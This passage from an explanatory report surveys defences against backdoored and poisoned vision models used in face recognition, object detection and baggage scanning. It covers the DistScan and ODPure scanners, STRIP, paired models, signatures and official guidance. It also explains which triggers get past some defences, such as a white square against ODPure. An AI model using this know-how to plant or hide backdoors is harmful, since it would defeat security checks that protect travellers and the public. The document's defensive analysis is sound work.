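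Their scanner, DistScan, measures the distortion with a standard formula for comparing two sets of proportions, P and Q:

D = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2 and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ p × log(p / m)

D is zero if the proportions are identical, and the scanner flags a detector when D exceeds a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 288 detectors, of which 216 had a backdoor. It found 204 of these and falsely flagged a clean detector in one of the 12 test settings, for an average accuracy of 97%. But they chose the threshold that worked best on these same detectors, so a buyer should expect somewhat lower accuracy. They also included only backdoors that almost completely ruined detection when the trigger was present.

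Results were weaker on a further 360 detectors, which covered newer designs and triggers that affect single objects. The estimated chance that a random backdoored detector gets a higher D than a random clean one averaged 87% across settings, where guessing would give 50%. Two earlier scanners scored 58% and 73%.

Small changes in DistScan's settings can make it much less accurate. It ignores candidates with a score below 0.0005. Raising this limit to 0.001 for the detector Faster R-CNN on one dataset reduced DistScan's average accuracy from 95% to 68%.

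The scanner also needs the frequency of each kind of object in the training data, which the buyer would normally get from the supplier. A dishonest supplier could adjust these numbers to fit the backdoored model. The scan has nothing to compare in a camera system that detects only people, because the proportion for a single label is always 100%. The method seems better suited to baggage scanners, which distinguish many kinds of object, but nobody has reported testing it on X-ray images.

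### Cleaning each image in use

Some defences check each image the model receives instead of changing the model. STRIP blends the image with several clean ones. An ordinary face soon becomes unrecognisable, so the model gives a different name for each blend, while a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. In the test with everyday objects, the researchers set STRIP to flag 5% of clean photos, and it caught only 11% to 41% of those with a trigger, because real objects fade in the blend just as faces do.

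*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to destroy the trigger and keep everything else in the image. The program makes 45 damaged copies of each image, for example by blurring it or adding noise or artificial snow. An AI image restorer repairs each copy, and the detector searches them all for objects. The program accepts an object only if at least ten detections agree on its label and approximate position. Real objects tend to survive most kinds of damage, while a chessboard trigger survives only some.

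The table gives the attack success rates across two detectors and two datasets. The ball is a picture of a Poké Ball, a toy from the Pokémon games.

| Attack | Chessboard, before | Chessboard, after | Ball, after | White square, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object gets the wrong label | 88% to 95% | 2% to 17% | 20% to 46% | 53% to 73% |
| Object disappears | 69% to 100% | 19% to 28% | 18% to 35% | 24% to 56% |
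| Detector invents an object | 65% to 100% | 0% | 7% to 29% | 37% to 57% |

An attacker who knows about this defence would use the white square, which has no fine detail to destroy. Zeng and colleagues write that their method still cuts the white square's success rate by more than 60%, but the reductions in their detailed results are all smaller than that. A real T-shirt or umbrella used as a trigger might also survive, since the restorer is good at bringing back ordinary objects. The tests used only digital triggers.

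Cleaning takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. A camera that records 25 frames per second would need 375 such cards to keep up. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the method to check stored images and clean datasets, and it could also help investigators re-examine footage after an incident.

### Comparing two models

Two independently made models are unlikely to have the same backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues describe model pairing, a method by Unnervik and colleagues that runs several face extractors side by side. Unnervik and colleagues used it against backdoors that let one particular attacker pass as one particular victim. Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but have not tested this. They note that it needs more computing power and at least one model known to be clean.

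How the operator should combine the two models' answers depends on the attack. A passport gate should require both models to accept the traveller, because the danger is a false match, while a watchlist should count an alert from either model, because the danger is a miss. Both rules increase other errors. If each model wrongly rejects 2% of honest travellers and the models' errors are independent, the gate will reject 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of them. On the watchlist, false alerts would roughly double.

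Comparing a model's matches with those of a second model is one of the few defences that also works against edits without a trigger. A model edited to hide one person would fail to match that person's photos, but a clean second model would still match them. The comparison is less useful against triggers that hide the face itself. If a faint wave pattern on people's faces also makes the second model mistake them for one another, it would accept the intruder too.

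The two models also have to be independent. If both suppliers started from the same downloaded model or trained on the same poisoned dataset, both systems could fail on the same trigger. Choosing two brands doesn't rule this out, so a buyer should ask where each model and its training data came from.

### Signatures, enrolment and human review

A digital signature on a dataset or model file proves who released it and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher signs a hash of the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This check would stop an attacker who breaks into a model hub and swaps a file, or who buys an expired domain and serves new pictures. A dishonest publisher can still sign a poisoned file, but the signature records who was responsible.

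Supervised enrolment protects the gallery against triggers, printed patches and blended passport photos. Photographing people again later without accessories also helps, because someone who enrolled wearing a trigger may no longer match their reference photo when they take it off.

Human review works best against false matches. A guard who compares the visitor with the stored photo may notice that they are different people, or that the visitor is holding up something odd, such as a sticky note. Missed threats are harder to catch because the system raises no alarm, so the operator has to check some of the cases it passed. If screeners open a random 1% of the bags the system did not flag, a smuggler with one bag has a 1% chance of being caught, and one who sends ten bags has about a 10% chance. Those odds may be too low to deter smugglers, but over months the checks could reveal that a scanner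 keeps missing the same thing.

The table matches the main attacks with the defences most likely to stop them. Several pairings are based on how the attack works, and nobody has tested them in a real building.

| Attack | Defences likely to help | Defences that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one backdoor in a face matcher | Supervised enrolment; cap on photos per person; second model | Accuracy tests; file signatures if the publisher is dishonest |
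| Edit that hides a person | Matching two photos of everyone on the watchlist; second model | Data filters; trigger searches; supervised enrolment |
| Edit that merges two people | Second model; guard who compares faces | Data filters; trigger searches; supervised enrolment |
| Blended passport photo | Photo taken by trusted staff | Any check of the model |
| Face added to the gallery | Comparing enrolled users with the staff list | Any check of the model |
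| T-shirt or umbrella that hides its wearer | Checking boxes in the resized training images; second detector | Supervised enrolment; reviewing alarms |
| Mislabelled copies of malware | Limits on near-identical files; separate antivirus software | File signatures; filters for unusual files |
| Model file swapped on a hub | Digital signature | Accuracy tests |

### Official guidance and law

The NIST document on attacks against machine learning lists defences for four categories of poisoning: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. A buyer can use these terms in a contract, for instance to require a supplier to explain how it deals with each. But the document is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

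In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on AI data security with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to record where their data came from, check it against hashes, sign approved versions and control who can change them. It also warns about expired domains in web datasets. These measures work better against tampering with stored files than against a poisoned photo that was already in the dataset when it was signed.

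Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. This includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and evasion. The Act does not specify which test a supplier must run, and given the results above, it would be hard to name one that reliably finds backdoors.

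These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes police cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, but not systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a passport gate or a door lock with a card reader. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. For airport security equipment, the EU only has to take these requirements into account when it writes the technical rules.

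### What official tests look for

NIST tests finished face recognition software from developers on large private collections of photos and publishes its error rates and speeds. The tests do not check for backdoors, so a backdoored matcher could rank near the top. An edit that hides one person would also go unnoticed unless the collection included several photos of that person, and even then it would barely affect the average. The copy that a customer installs may also differ from the one NIST tested.

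Separately from its face recognition accuracy tests, NIST runs a public ranking for TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which teams try to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Wang and colleagues note that TrojAI supplies clean example images and statistics about each model's training data. Vendors of face recognition software do not have to provide either to enter NIST's accuracy tests.

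Airport scanners must pass government tests in both the United States and Europe. Public descriptions of these tests cover how well a machine detects explosives and other threats and how often it raises false alarms. They do not mention backdoors, but governments keep the detailed standards secret, so outsiders cannot be sure whether the tests check for them. A test that used only standard weapons and explosives in ordinary bags would, like any other accuracy test, miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test items.
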